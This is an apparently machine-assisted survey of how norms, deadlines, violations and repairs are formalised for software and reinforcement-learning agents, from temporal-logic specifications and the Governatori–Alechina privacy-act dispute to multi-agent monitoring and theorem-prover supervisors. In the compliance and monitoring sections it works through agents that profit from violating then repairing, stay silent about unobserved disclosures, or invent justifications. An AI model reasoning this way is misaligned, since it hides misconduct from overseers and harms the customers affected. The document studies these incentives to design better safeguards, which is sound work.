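| Achievement | G(a → (b R not e)) | F(a and (not b U e)) |
| Maintenance | G(a → (e R b)) | F(a and (not e U not b)) |

An agent violates an achievement obligation if a happens and b stays false until the deadline. It violates a maintenance obligation if a happens and b is false at any step up to and including the deadline. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan represent all three types by their violation specifications. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which an agent has several separate goals.) The paper represents a permission by a formula for the cases it excuses, so an exception for court-ordered disclosures would be F(d and court order).

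The formulas settle some cases that a drafter may not have noticed. If the agent first tells the customer at the step when midnight arrives, it is too late according to the table, because b was false at every step before e. Under the slightly different definition in the survey in Villata's collection, the agent violates the duty only if b is still false at the deadline itself, so the same notice would be on time. If the company switches the agent off at 11 pm and the agent has not yet told the customer, the trace ends before midnight and the agent has not violated the duty.

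For the disclosure norms, let t be the act of telling the customer and m the arrival of midnight. As before, d means disclosing a record and q means stopping and reporting. If a trace covers a single day and the agent must stop and report as soon as midnight arrives, the violation specifications are:

| Norm | Violation specification |
|---|---|
| Don't disclose | F d |
| After a disclosure, tell the customer before midnight | F(d and (not t U m)) |
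| If midnight arrives first, stop and report | F(d and (not t U (m and not q))) |

An agent that discloses nothing makes none of these formulas true. If it discloses a record and tells the customer at 5 pm, it makes only the first one true. If it does not tell the customer but stops and reports, it makes the first two true. If it keeps working instead, it makes all three true. The formulas therefore distinguish repaired violations from unrepaired ones and identify which norms the agent violated. If "stop" means "stay stopped until the operator allows a restart", the company also needs a maintenance obligation with the restart as its deadline.

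### Before and after the deadline

A single rule can create more than one type of duty. *Obligations with deadlines and maintained interdictions in privacy regulation frameworks* (Piolle and Demazeau, 2008) gives the example of a rule that an agent must inform users about any process involving their personal data at least a week before starting it. If the agent hasn't informed a user yet, it has a maintenance obligation not to start the process during the coming week. If it plans to start the process in a month, it has an achievement obligation to inform the user at least a week before that date.

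They propose eight requirements for an operator that means "p is obligatory before this date". Some are formal, such as the requirement that a deadline must occur exactly once and lie in the future. Others determine what happens around a violation:

- The duty stays in force from one step to the next until the agent fulfils it or the deadline arrives.
- If the agent misses the deadline, the duty lapses.
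- A violation is an event at a particular moment and not a state that continues.
- A duty to do something by one date implies a duty to do it by any later date.

Piolle and Demazeau admit that the second of these is a debatable philosophical choice. It would be wrong for rent, which a tenant still owes after the due date. They point out that a separate contrary-to-duty norm can still deal with the missed deadline. For example, the company could add a duty to tell the customer by noon if the agent missed midnight. Without such a norm, a notice at 1 am makes no difference, because F(d and (not t U m)) is already true of the trace.

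Whether to model a violation as an event or a state depends on what else the logic can express. Frank Dignum and others earlier modelled it as a state that persisted after the deadline, since their logic could not refer to the past. Piolle and Demazeau's logic can refer to the past, so it can record a violation as an event at midnight and still express at noon that it occurred.

The last requirement could lead a program to count many violations for a single omission. Anyone who must do something by midnight must also have done it by 1 am, so an agent that tells nobody misses the deadlines at midnight, 1 am, 2 am and so on. An operator that Piolle and Demazeau adapt from work by Demolombe avoids this because it supports the later deadlines only if the agent met the first one. None of the three existing operators they examine fully satisfies all eight requirements.

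Repairs need deadlines too. The formula G(d → F t) means that after any disclosure, the agent eventually tells the customer. On an infinite trace, this norm gives the agent no reason to send the notice today rather than tomorrow. A program monitoring the agent could never report a violation, however long the customer had waited.

### Matching repairs with violations

Once an agent has disclosed a record, F d stays true of the trace permanently. A second disclosure does not change this, so the formula cannot distinguish one violation of the ban from two.

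Programs usually check an LTLf formula with a finite automaton, a machine that reads a trace step by step and reaches an accepting state if the formula is true. Neufeld and colleagues count violations by resetting the automaton after each one. For punctual and achievement obligations, it returns to its initial state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to the state it was in just before the violation, because the obligation is still in force and the agent can violate it again at the next step. An agent that should stay stopped but works for three steps therefore commits three violations.

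Resetting works well for the ban on disclosure but less well for the duty to tell the customer. Suppose the agent discloses one record at 3 pm and another at 4 pm, and tells nobody. The automaton for F(d and (not t U m)) tracks whether any notice is outstanding but not how many, so it counts one violation at midnight. If the agent sends a single notice at 5 pm, the automaton counts none. That may be right if both records belong to one customer and the notice mentions both, but if they belong to two customers, one remains uninformed.

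Mellema and Dignum's 2022 framework deals with this by giving each violation a time. They wanted to simulate societies in which agents react to one another's violations, and existing logics were not suited to this. A logic from 1994 numbered violations by norm, so it couldn't represent two violations of the same norm. A later logic of deadlines couldn't handle repeated duties such as paying rent, because once an agent had done the required act, it could no longer violate the duty.

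In Mellema and Dignum's logic, each moment has a single past but may have many possible futures. A basic statement has roughly the form "agent a violated norm i at time v by doing p". Another form covers violations by omission, where the agent let a deadline pass. These statements stay true forever, so repair doesn't remove a violation from the record. A program checks whether a violation is new by comparing the time of the violation with the current time.

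A violation counts as repaired once the agent has performed enough repairs since it occurred. The number it needs is the number of violations that were still unrepaired at that moment, including the new one. Two disclosures and two notices would work as follows:

| Time | Event | 3 pm disclosure | 4 pm disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pm | First disclosure | Unrepaired | |
| 4 pm | Second disclosure | Unrepaired | Unrepaired |
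| 5 pm | First notice | Repaired | Unrepaired |
| 6 pm | Second notice | Repaired | Repaired |

The first disclosure needs one notice after 3 pm. The second needs two notices after 4 pm, because two violations were unrepaired at that point. In effect, each repair applies to the oldest unrepaired violation.

This rule makes sense for litter, where any piece the agent picks up leaves the plaza cleaner. It is risky for disclosures, because the framework labels a repair only with the norm and the agent. If the 5 pm notice went to the customer whose record the agent disclosed at 4 pm, it would still count as a repair for the 3 pm disclosure. A company can avoid this by creating a separate copy of the norm for each customer.

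The framework has other limits, most of which Mellema and Dignum acknowledge. An agent cannot have two duties with different deadlines under the same norm at once, so a tenant has no duty to pay June's rent until they have paid May's or its deadline has passed. The method for deciding which action caused a violation is preliminary, and it brings back the usual problems with the material conditional. Nobody has established whether a program can always decide what follows in this logic. The paper illustrates the definitions with small diagrams and the littering example but doesn't report a simulation.

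### Why a duty and its repair need separate formulas

LTL has an "and", so it is tempting to combine a ban with its repair:

- G(not a) and G(a → F b)

This means "never a, and whenever a, then eventually b". Like the full-compliance test in the merchant game, it is equivalent to "never a" alone, because the second half matters only if a happens, which already makes the first half false.

For an agent, the problem arises right after a violation. Suppose a is a disclosure at 3 pm and b is telling the customer. After the disclosure, the second half of the formula still requires the agent to tell the customer, but the first half is already false, so the whole formula is false whatever the agent does next. An agent that tries to maximise its chance of satisfying the formula therefore has no reason to prefer telling the customer to carrying on as if nothing had happened, because the chance is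 zero either way.

Restarting the evaluation at 3:01 pm doesn't help either. The ban applies again from that moment, as it should, but the disclosure is now in the past. LTL's operators refer only to the present and future, so the new evaluation doesn't require a notice.

The collapse happens only when the condition that triggers the repair violates the ban. If the company allows disclosures under a court order but wants customers told about those too, the combined formula requires notices for these lawful disclosures but still gives no guidance after an unlawful one. A drafter who tested the formula only on lawful disclosures would think it worked.

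Neufeld and colleagues therefore keep a violation specification for each norm. After a disclosure, F d is true and will stay true, but F(d and (not t U m)) is still undecided. The agent can still end the day with one violation instead of two, and it has a reason to do so if each violation carries its own penalty, as in their training. The formulas make separate penalties possible but don't by themselves give the agent that reason.

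### The Privacy Act dispute

Guido Governatori doubted that temporal logic could represent legal norms at all. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, he tests it on his invented privacy act, whose clauses have the same structure as some in Australian law:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
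3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

The act defines personal and medical information so that they don't overlap. Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both kinds, then realises that it should not have collected the personal information and destroys it without looking at it. According to Governatori, destroying the information excuses the first offence but doesn't mean the organisation had permission to collect it. The ban on collecting medical information was therefore in force, and the organisation violated it.

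To translate the act, Governatori starts from the natural idea that a ban on p means "always not p". Permission is usually the absence of a ban, so "p is permitted" becomes "not always not p", which is the same as "eventually p". The direct translation of a violation of the ban on collecting personal information is "(G not personal) and personal", where G means "always" and "personal" means that the organisation collects personal information. This is a contradiction, because G includes the present moment, so a defence with that condition would never apply.

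Governatori avoids the problem with a temporal version of ⊗. In this version, p ⊗ q is true if either of these holds:

- p is true at every step.
- p is false at some step, and q is true at that step or a later one.

The four resulting norms are all true of the trace in which the organisation collects both kinds of information at one step and destroys the personal information at the next:

| Norm | Why it is true of this trace |
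|---|---|
| not order → (not personal ⊗ destroy) | The organisation collects personal information, then destroys it |
| order → F personal | There is no court order |
| G(not personal) → G(not medical) | The organisation does collect personal information, so the condition is false |
| F personal → F medical | The organisation collects both |

Every norm is true, so the verdict is "compliant". Governatori presented the act and the scenario to about a dozen legal professionals, including corporate counsel, high court judges and law professors, and all of them agreed without hesitation that collecting the medical information was illegal. He calls this a "pseudo empirical validation", and notes that only a court, or another body with authority to interpret a real act of this kind, could properly confirm their answer. The poll is informal, but it only has to support a reading of three short clauses,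 and that reading is hard to dispute.

The third norm causes most of the problems because it bans collecting medical information only if the organisation never collects personal information. An organisation that collects only medical information violates the norm, but its conduct becomes legal if it commits a further offence by collecting some personal information and then destroys that information. The second and fourth norms are just as strange because they turn permissions into duties. If there is a court order, the organisation must collect personal information at some point, and then it must collect medical information too.

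Governatori and Mustafa Hashmi made a similar case about business processes, where several frameworks used temporal logic to check whether a company's procedures comply with the law. *No Time for Compliance* (2015) gives another example, based on real norms, where they think LTL gives the wrong result.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the example shows only that this translation fails. "Permitted" and "eventually true" have completely different meanings, so it's not surprising that swapping one for the other leads to odd verdicts. They don't translate the act clause by clause. Instead, they write formulas for the kinds of trace it distinguishes, which are given here in slightly simplified form:

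| Status | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(order or (not personal and not medical)) |
| Weakly compliant | F(not order and personal) and G((not order and personal) → F destroy) and G(not order → not medical) |
| Violating | F(not order and (medical or (personal and not F destroy))) |

A trace is weakly compliant if the organisation collects personal information illegally at least once, destroys it after each illegal collection, and never collects medical information without a court order. Every possible trace has exactly one of the three statuses. Under the formulas, the disputed trace is violating because the organisation collects medical information without a court order. This matches the lawyers' conclusion.

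Alechina and colleagues also show that the temporal ⊗ needs no new operator, since p ⊗ q is equivalent to "G p or F(not p and F q)". If a program evaluates this formula only at the start of a trace, one repaired violation satisfies it, even if the organisation later collects more information and keeps it. Governatori's check avoids this problem by requiring the norms to be true at every step.

Neither side's formulas capture the defence exactly. The act requires the organisation to destroy the information before accessing it, but an organisation that reads everything first and destroys it a year later still satisfies the formulas. Alechina and colleagues suggest "not read U destroyed" as a better condition, and they note that a real law would probably include a time limit. They kept the simpler version to make comparison with Governatori's formulas easier.

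### Describing violations and deriving duties

Governatori had anticipated both parts of this reply. He agreed that using "eventually" for permission was open to objection, but thought it was the natural choice if permission is the absence of a ban. Without it, he argued, LTL cannot express permissions, and the act shows that permissions help determine which bans are in force. He also accepted that someone could list all the legal traces and derive a specification from them, but considered this useless because humans would first have to work out which norms apply at each moment and which traces violate them. Checking the legal traces against the specification would then always succeed and reveal nothing new.

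The last point is too strong. The three formulas also classify traces that nobody has thought about yet, so a company could use them to monitor an agent. But Governatori is right that Alechina and colleagues did the legal reasoning themselves. The third clause makes the legality of collecting medical information depend on a permission, and no permission appears in the formulas. Alechina and colleagues worked out that the permission exists only when there is a court order, and wrote that condition directly into the formulas.

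Suppose the legislature changes the first clause so that a person's consent also permits the collection of personal information. Consent then permits the collection of medical information too, even though the third clause is unchanged. A set of rules that contains "if collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information" gives the new answer automatically. With the LTL formulas, someone would have to notice that the amendment affects medical information and then revise all three by hand.

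Neufeld and colleagues, in their paper on safe reinforcement learning, prove that no LTL formula can both mean "p is obligatory given q" and be true of exactly the traces that comply with this obligation. If one did, its negation would mean "p is not obligatory given q", which is a permission. Nobody can violate a permission, so every trace complies with it, and the negation would have to be true of every trace. Any trace that complies with the obligation would then make both the formula and its negation true, which is impossible.

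The proof doesn't affect compliance specifications. The negation of G(q → p) means that someone has violated the norm, not that the norm doesn't exist, and a program that only classifies traces just needs to detect violations. So LTL can describe which traces violate a norm, as Alechina and colleagues claim, but it can't be used to derive which norms are in force, which is what Governatori wanted from a logic of norms. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues still held that no formula of LTL or LTLf faithfully models an obligation, and they used violation specifications instead.

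Governatori also suspected that the problem wasn't limited to temporal logic. Many logics count something as permitted if it is true in at least one legal situation. If a situation is still legal, though less than ideal, after a violation is repaired, then the violation is true in a legal situation and so counts as permitted. He says standard deontic logic reproduces the paradox, and conjectures that other logics with this definition have similar paradoxes. A program that uses the compliance reading of repair therefore has to keep "this conduct is acceptable overall" separate from "this act was permitted", or each excused violation may create further permissions.

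Other formalisms can track which obligations are in force over time. *Obligation-Producing Actions* gives a method that lets a program determine whether an obligation will hold after a series of actions by reasoning backwards to the initial state, but the method does not yet cover obligations that begin with a violation.

A program can also do some of the legal reasoning before anyone uses LTL. An algorithm by Neufeld and colleagues goes through every combination of the basic facts and uses a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic to find which obligations hold in each. It then produces an LTL formula that rules out every combination that violates an obligation. After an amendment, the company can change the rules and run the algorithm again. The number of combinations grows quickly, though, and because the result is a single formula for avoiding every violation, it has the same defect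 as a ban joined to its repair.

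## Detecting violations and enforcing repair among many agents

A violation specification can catch an agent that failed to inform a customer only if some program observes the agent's trace. Somebody then has to respond. Researchers study this problem in normative multi-agent systems, where several agents pursue their own goals under a shared set of norms. Monitors look for violations, and an institution, which may be a program, decides what to do about them.

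A designer can sometimes make violations impossible, for example by blocking every outgoing message that contains a customer's record. Researchers call this regimentation, and it leaves no violations to repair. The alternative is enforcement, which lets agents violate norms but attaches consequences to violations. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn against regimenting everything just because software makes it easy. People sometimes need to break rules, and their reasons for doing so can show that a norm needs changing.

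### The life of a norm

An institution usually stores each norm as a record with separate fields. Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, use a condition, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction, and add the agent's name when there are several agents. Mellema and Dignum's longer list also has a place for repair. With an invented sanction, the record for the duty to tell a customer about a disclosure might be:

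| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Addressee | The customer-service agent |
| Activation condition | The agent discloses a record |
| Content | Obligation to tell the customer |
| Deadline | Midnight |
| Repair if violated | Stop work and report to the operator |
| Sanction if violated | The operator cuts off access to records |

The norm is inactive until the agent discloses a record, say at 3 pm. The disclosure activates the norm (many papers say "detaches"), creating a duty specific to this record and customer. The duty stays in force after the disclosure. If the agent tells the customer at 5 pm, it has fulfilled the duty. If it hasn't done so by midnight, it has violated the duty, and the operator can apply the sanction. The violation also activates the duty to stop and report, which goes through the same stages.

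Under Alechina and colleagues' definitions, a duty ends immediately after the agent fulfils or violates it, unless its condition activates it again. The ban on disclosure comes back into force at once because its condition always holds. The duty to tell the customer lapses at midnight.

### Adding norms to a system

A designer who adds norms to a system wants to know what the agents will still be able to do, and what sanctions they will incur. Alechina and colleagues start with a model of everything the agents can physically do. They unroll it into a tree of all possible runs and mark each state in which an agent violates a norm with that norm's sanction. They call the result a normative update. They need the tree because whether a state violates a norm can depend on what happened earlier. For example, an uninformed customer at midnight is a violation only if the agent had already disclosed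 the customer's record. One special sanction represents regimentation by deleting the whole run from the tree.

They then extend a standard logic of branching time with limits on sanctions. In the extended logic, E≤Z F p means that some run reaches p while incurring no sanctions beyond those in Z, which can list the same sanction several times. If s is the sanction for disclosing a record, the company could check two things:

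- E≤0 F answered: the agent can answer the customer's question without incurring any sanction.
- not E≤{s} F uninformed: no run leaves a customer uninformed at midnight, after a disclosure, for the price of the disclosure alone.

A version for many agents expresses whether a group has a strategy that achieves something within a sanction limit, whatever the other agents do.

Alechina and colleagues prove that checking such formulas is PSPACE-complete for a single agent and still in PSPACE for many agents. The memory required therefore grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but no known method always runs in polynomial time. The hardness proof uses norms as a kind of memory. A run first picks "true" or "false" for each variable in a logical puzzle, and prohibitions then sanction it if it later uses a different value, so checking for a sanction-free run solves the puzzle. They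 also mention an algorithm whose running time is exponential in the sanction limit but polynomial in the number of states and transitions, so questions about a few sanctions may be manageable even in large systems.

The framework has sanctions but no repairs. A designer can add a repair as another norm, but a norm's condition can refer only to physical facts, not to violations. The designer can therefore write "If a record has been disclosed, tell the customer", but this norm also applies to disclosures that a court ordered, unless its condition excludes them. The update also applies a sanction to every violation, so its guarantees assume that the monitor detects every violation.

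### Choosing whether to comply

An agent that knows the norms still has to decide whether to follow them. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, describe a planner that generates every possible plan and scores each one:

utility = total value of the goals achieved − total penalty for the norms violated

In their example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. It earns 25 points for running a hospital and 18 for organising a survivors' camp. It loses 5 points for building a shelter too soon after detecting a shock, and 10 for failing to stop the water supply promptly after detecting poison. The planner finds three plans. The first achieves only the hospital goal and scores 25. The second achieves both goals but violates the shelter norm twice, so it scores 33. The third achieves both goals without a violation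 and scores 43, so the agent complies.

Complying isn't always best under this formula. Suppose a hospital urgently needs a record of a customer's allergies, but the company's norms forbid disclosing it, even in an emergency. Helping the hospital is worth 20 to the customer-service agent, and clearing a backlog of questions is worth 3. The agent loses 8 for disclosing the record and 6 for failing to tell the customer about the disclosure by midnight. It has time to write to the customer or clear the backlog, but not both.

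| Plan | Goals | Penalties | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, clear the backlog | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Disclose, tell the customer | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Disclose, clear the backlog, tell nobody | 23 | 14 | 9 |

The best plan is to violate the ban and then repair the violation, because helping the hospital outweighs the penalty and the backlog combined, and the backlog is a smaller loss than the penalty for silence.

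An agent can treat repair as permission to violate a norm. With the same numbers, an agent that valued a marketing firm's request at 20 would sell the record and send the notice. A penalty above 17 would prevent this, but the agent would then refuse the hospital too, so an explicit exception for emergencies is better than a higher penalty. Cancelling the disclosure penalty once the agent has told the customer would be even worse, because the agent would then gain from any disclosure worth more than 3.

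Shams and colleagues present their implementation as a proof of concept. In their notation, only an action can activate a norm, so a missed deadline can't activate the duty to stop and report. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) also studies planning with penalties, for cases such as emergencies where an agent has to break a rule to reach an important goal. In ten traffic scenarios, each run with and without an emergency, its planner took 2.6 to 3.5 seconds, compared with 3.6 to 5.5 for an earlier version.

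Weighing goals can also lead an agent to abandon duties it could have kept. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) tested five designs of a rescue agent in 1,000 simulated scenarios. A user assigned the agent one victim, and it could come across others. Two of the designs avoided hazardous areas and made detours to save other victims. One of these, the "dutiful" agent, made at most one detour per mission, and only if it could still reach its assigned victim in time. When hazards didn't slow the agents down, it rescued the assigned victim in 81% of scenarios, compared with 51% for the other design, and saved more victims overall (1.54 on average, compared with 1.36). The paper calls these changes of plan "repair", but they only correct tasks the agent has yet to carry out, and an agent that lets its assigned victim die has no obligation to make amends.

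### Repair owed to a named party

A penalty lowers the agent's score but gives the customer nothing. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, instead builds norms out of commitments. Each commitment has a debtor, a creditor, a group that provides the social context, and a condition that the debtor must bring about. The customer-service agent could be the debtor, the customer the creditor, and the company and its customers the group. The condition would be that the customer knows about the disclosure.

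This makes it possible to specify who can change a duty. The creditor or the group can release the debtor, so a customer who doesn't care about the disclosure can release the agent from making it. The debtor can cancel a commitment only as the group's policies allow, and a policy could require the debtor to take on a new commitment to compensate the creditor. Other operations transfer the debt to another agent or the claim to another creditor.

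Singh gives the example of Andy, who accidentally damages someone's car in a parking lot. If he had borrowed the car, he might have explicitly promised to repair any damage. If not, a convention of his society might commit him to repairing it, or he might hold himself to the rule that good people fix what they damage. The repair is the same in each case, but the last rule may be his own policy rather than a norm of his society. Singh makes recovery from such lapses a central theme and attributes the contrary-to-duty paradox to traditional deontic logic's neglect of it. However, the paper leaves out time and a formal semantics, so it doesn't establish which conclusions would follow from Chisholm's sentences.

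Chopra and Singh, in *Custard*, later developed a language that turns norms into database queries. In their main example, patients store health data with an online provider, which forbids anyone who accesses the data to forward it. The queries find which instances of a norm are active, fulfilled or violated, and one norm can use the violation of another as its condition. Chopra and Singh mention a commitment to inform patients when someone violates a ban on disclosing their information, which is almost exactly what the disclosure agent needs. Its norms could take this form:

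| Norm | Owed to | Activated by | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on disclosure | The company | Access to a record | Not disclose it |
| Commitment to tell | The customer | Violation of the ban | Tell the customer before midnight |
| Commitment to report | The operator | Violation of the commitment to tell | Stop and report |

Only a violation activates the commitment to tell the customer, so lawful disclosures don't activate it if the ban exempts them. Chopra and Singh also prove that once a query has found a violation, later events, such as telling the customer, never remove it. The queries return a missed duty only after its deadline has passed.

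Custard doesn't mark one norm as making amends for another, so the designer would still have to decide which commitments count as repairs.

### Violations that nobody observes

Custard's queries use only recorded events. If the log omits a disclosure, the queries find no violation, and the commitment to tell the customer never becomes active in the database. In Singh's account, whether an agent has met a commitment depends on what actually happened, so the agent still owes the customer a notice even though the database doesn't show it.

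In their 2018 survey *Monitoring norms*, Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith call a monitor partial if it can't tell some pairs of traces apart. For example, a monitor that observes messages but not their contents can't distinguish a disclosure from a harmless reply. A designer can give the monitor more information or weaken the norm until the monitor can detect every violation. Weakening the norm would be a poor choice here, since a ban that covers only visible disclosures leaves customers unprotected from the others. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, Criado and Such (2015) instead have the monitor reconstruct actions it missed from those it observed.

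Agents can also monitor one another. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and Kash, 2016) describes a system in which agents pay for services in an internal currency, and these fees fund the incentives for monitoring. Fines would be an unreliable source of funding because an agent could avoid them by leaving and returning under another identity. In some cases, no agent violates a norm in equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In others, the designers can make violations as rare as they like but cannot eliminate them. Simulations suggest that the results hold with as few as 1,000 agents.

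Under the prompt in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), all agents are responsible for reporting violations by others, but they aren't asked to report their own. A reported agent may be banned. After a report, a separate language model rates the reported agent's recent actions as a violation, uncertain or no violation.

However, the agent that made a hidden disclosure may be the only one that knows about it. Whether it must report itself depends on how the company words the norm. "If you disclose a record, tell the customer" applies whether or not anyone noticed, while "If the operator finds a disclosure, tell the customer" creates no duty until the operator finds one.

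Even with the right wording, the agent may do better by keeping quiet, because a notice reveals the violation. In the hospital example, suppose the company discovers an unreported disclosure with probability q and then applies both penalties. Telling the customer still has a utility of 12, while staying silent has an expected utility of 23 − 14q, so silence is better if q is below 11/14, or about 79%.

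The company could lower this threshold to 21% by waiving the penalty for disclosure when the agent tells the customer, but the agent would then face no penalty for disclosures it repairs. Raising the penalty for silence from 6 to 30 would lower the threshold to 29% without reducing the penalty for disclosure. These calculations apply only to agents that respond to penalties in this way, and the company would have to estimate how many violations it misses.

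### Different responses to different violations

Detecting a violation doesn't settle how the institution should respond. Slavkovik and colleagues define disobedience as intentional violation and distinguish four types of it, as well as unintentional violations:

| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | An agent doesn't know the norm | A proportionate, often milder response, and clearer information about the norm |
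| Direct | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | A sanction, and possibly better monitoring |
| Exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | A record of the breach, with the sanction waived or reduced |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images to promote breast cancer checks, and accept being banned | A sanction, and a review of the norm |
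| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off that fines don't matter to the rich | A sanction, and possibly a review of the sanctions |

The proposed system processes each event in three stages. It works out which norms were in force and which of them the agent violated, classifies any violation, and triggers the matching response. Direct disobedience is the default classification, so an agent whose excuse or justification fails the checks gets an ordinary sanction. Even a violation that others see counts as civil disobedience only if the agent openly declares it, explains it as a protest and is ready to accept the sanction.

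The system keeps the norms separate from the policy for enforcing them, so a breach stays on record even if the institution waives the taxi's fine. This waiver is called an "exception", but it differs from the rule that allows fences by the sea, under which the owner violates nothing. None of the five responses requires the violator to make amends, but a designer could add a duty that begins whenever the system records a breach, even if the institution waives the sanction. The agent that helped the hospital would then avoid the sanction but still have to tell the customer.

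Imperfect monitoring can undermine the checks on justifications. A justification must at least be relevant, fit the recorded account and not conflict with reliable evidence. An agent that was the only witness to a supposed emergency could invent a justification that passes all three tests, though it would receive a waiver only if the enforcement policy allowed one in those circumstances.

Slavkovik and colleagues argue for the design through examples but haven't implemented it. They assume the institution makes no mistakes and leave procedures for contesting its decisions to future work. They also exclude whistleblowing, so the system has no separate category for an agent that discloses a confidential record to warn the public of a danger.

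## Theorem provers and model checkers for learning agents

An institution responds to violations from outside the agent, but a designer can also build norms into how the agent chooses its actions. This is difficult if the agent learned its behaviour by trial and error, because nobody wrote the rules it follows. One approach gives the agent's situation and the norms to a theorem prover, which determines which actions comply. Another uses a model checker, a program that tests whether a formula is true of a model of a system, to find which obligations the agent's rewards imply.

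### How reinforcement learning works

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent chooses an action in its current state, receives a reward and moves to a new state, often partly by chance. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of each move make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state.

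The agent tries to maximise its total reward, with later rewards counting for less. It multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away is worth 7.29 now.

The Q-value Q(s,a) is the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy could simply choose the action with the highest one. Q-learning estimates these values from experience. After the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, it makes this update:

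Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′,a′))

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, determines how far the new experience shifts the old estimate. In small environments the agent keeps its Q-values in a table, but in larger ones it approximates them from features such as the distance to the nearest opponent.

### A supervisor with a theorem prover

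Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, attach a "normative supervisor" to an agent that has already learned its task. Four things happen before each action:

1. The supervisor combines facts about the current state with the norms to form a theory in defeasible deontic logic, where stronger rules defeat weaker ones.
2. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which actions are obligatory or forbidden.
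3. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions. If this leaves none, it keeps the "lesser evil", meaning the actions that conflict least with the norms.
4. The agent takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

The designer can change the norms without retraining the agent, and the supervisor logs every state in which no action complies.

The paper tests this on the arcade game Pac-Man, in a maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts. A special pellet makes the ghosts edible for a while, and eating one earns 200 points. The norm forbids eating them. Over 1,000 games, the results were:

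| | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Supervisor | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |

The agent lost the points for eating ghosts but won about as often. SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds per query on average. In most of the remaining violations, Pac-Man was in a corridor between two edible ghosts, where every available action risked eating one. The supervisor considers only the next action, so it could not keep Pac-Man out of such positions.

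Neufeld and colleagues tested a contrary-to-duty obligation in only one of these logged positions. The obligation was that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. The supervisor recommended only standing still, because moving would violate both norms. This obligation resembles the gentle murder more than a repair, since standing still does not make up for eating the ghost.

Another test allowed Pac-Man to eat freely for the rest of a game once it had eaten one ghost. In 1,000 games, it ate 97 ghosts and committed 55 violations, compared with 43 ghosts, each a violation, under the plain ban. The paper attributes the increase in violations to the extra rewards, which it says led the agent into more positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost. If so, the agent had learned to exploit what the norms allow after a violation. However, a difference of 12 violations could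 easily be due to chance.

### Learning the norms along with the task

A supervisor can also disrupt an agent's plans. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that has to turn back at a private road. If the car had learned about the ban on private roads during training, it could have planned another route.

The paper therefore gives the agent a second reward function, which is −1 when the prover finds that an action is forbidden and 0 otherwise. The agent learns separate Q-values for its task and for the norms. In one version, the agent first keeps the actions with the highest norm value and then chooses the best of them for its task. The size of the penalty doesn't matter in this version, because doubling it doubles every norm value and leaves their order unchanged.

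Neufeld tested this on a much smaller Pac-Man game, with a 5 × 3 grid and one ghost:

| What the agent learned | Supervisor during play | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | No | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Task only | Yes | 46.6% | 0 |
| Task and norms | No | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Task and norms | Yes | 86.3% | 0.001 |

Combining the two techniques worked best. Neufeld's later dissertation, *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023), also concludes that both have flaws and that designers should use them together. But giving the norms strict priority can backfire. In a larger maze, where the agent approximated its Q-values, the agent stayed at its starting position because it could not violate any norms there.

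### Why the agent ignored repair

Suppose a is obligatory, and b is obligatory if the agent doesn't do a. In a state where the agent can't do a, it has to choose between b and another action, c. Both choices violate the first norm and get a penalty of −1, so the agent has no reason to prefer b. The prover even derives that b is forbidden, because the agent can do only one thing at a time and an obligation to do a therefore rules out everything else.

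Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, shows this happening to the merchant who must avoid dangerous areas and negotiate with any bandits who attack. The trained merchant took the right route, but when bandits attacked, it fought them and kept its goods. The paper's correction is to count violations:

| Action during an attack | Norms violated | Penalty | Violation count |
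|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | Avoid danger, negotiate | −1 | 2 |
| Hand over the goods | Avoid danger | −1 | 1 |

The agent still first keeps the actions with the highest norm value. Among these, it now keeps those with the fewest immediate violations, and only then considers its task. With this change, the merchant handed over its goods in the first dangerous area, which it had to cross, and avoided the second.

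The original failure occurs only if the violation is still happening when the agent chooses whether to repair it, as when the merchant is standing in the dangerous area. Suppose a company bans disclosing a record, and the state includes whether a disclosure has happened. One step later, the agent is no longer disclosing anything, so it gets a penalty for carrying on working but none for telling the customer. But if the company bans leaving a record exposed, the violation continues, and the two actions get the same penalty unless the program counts violations.

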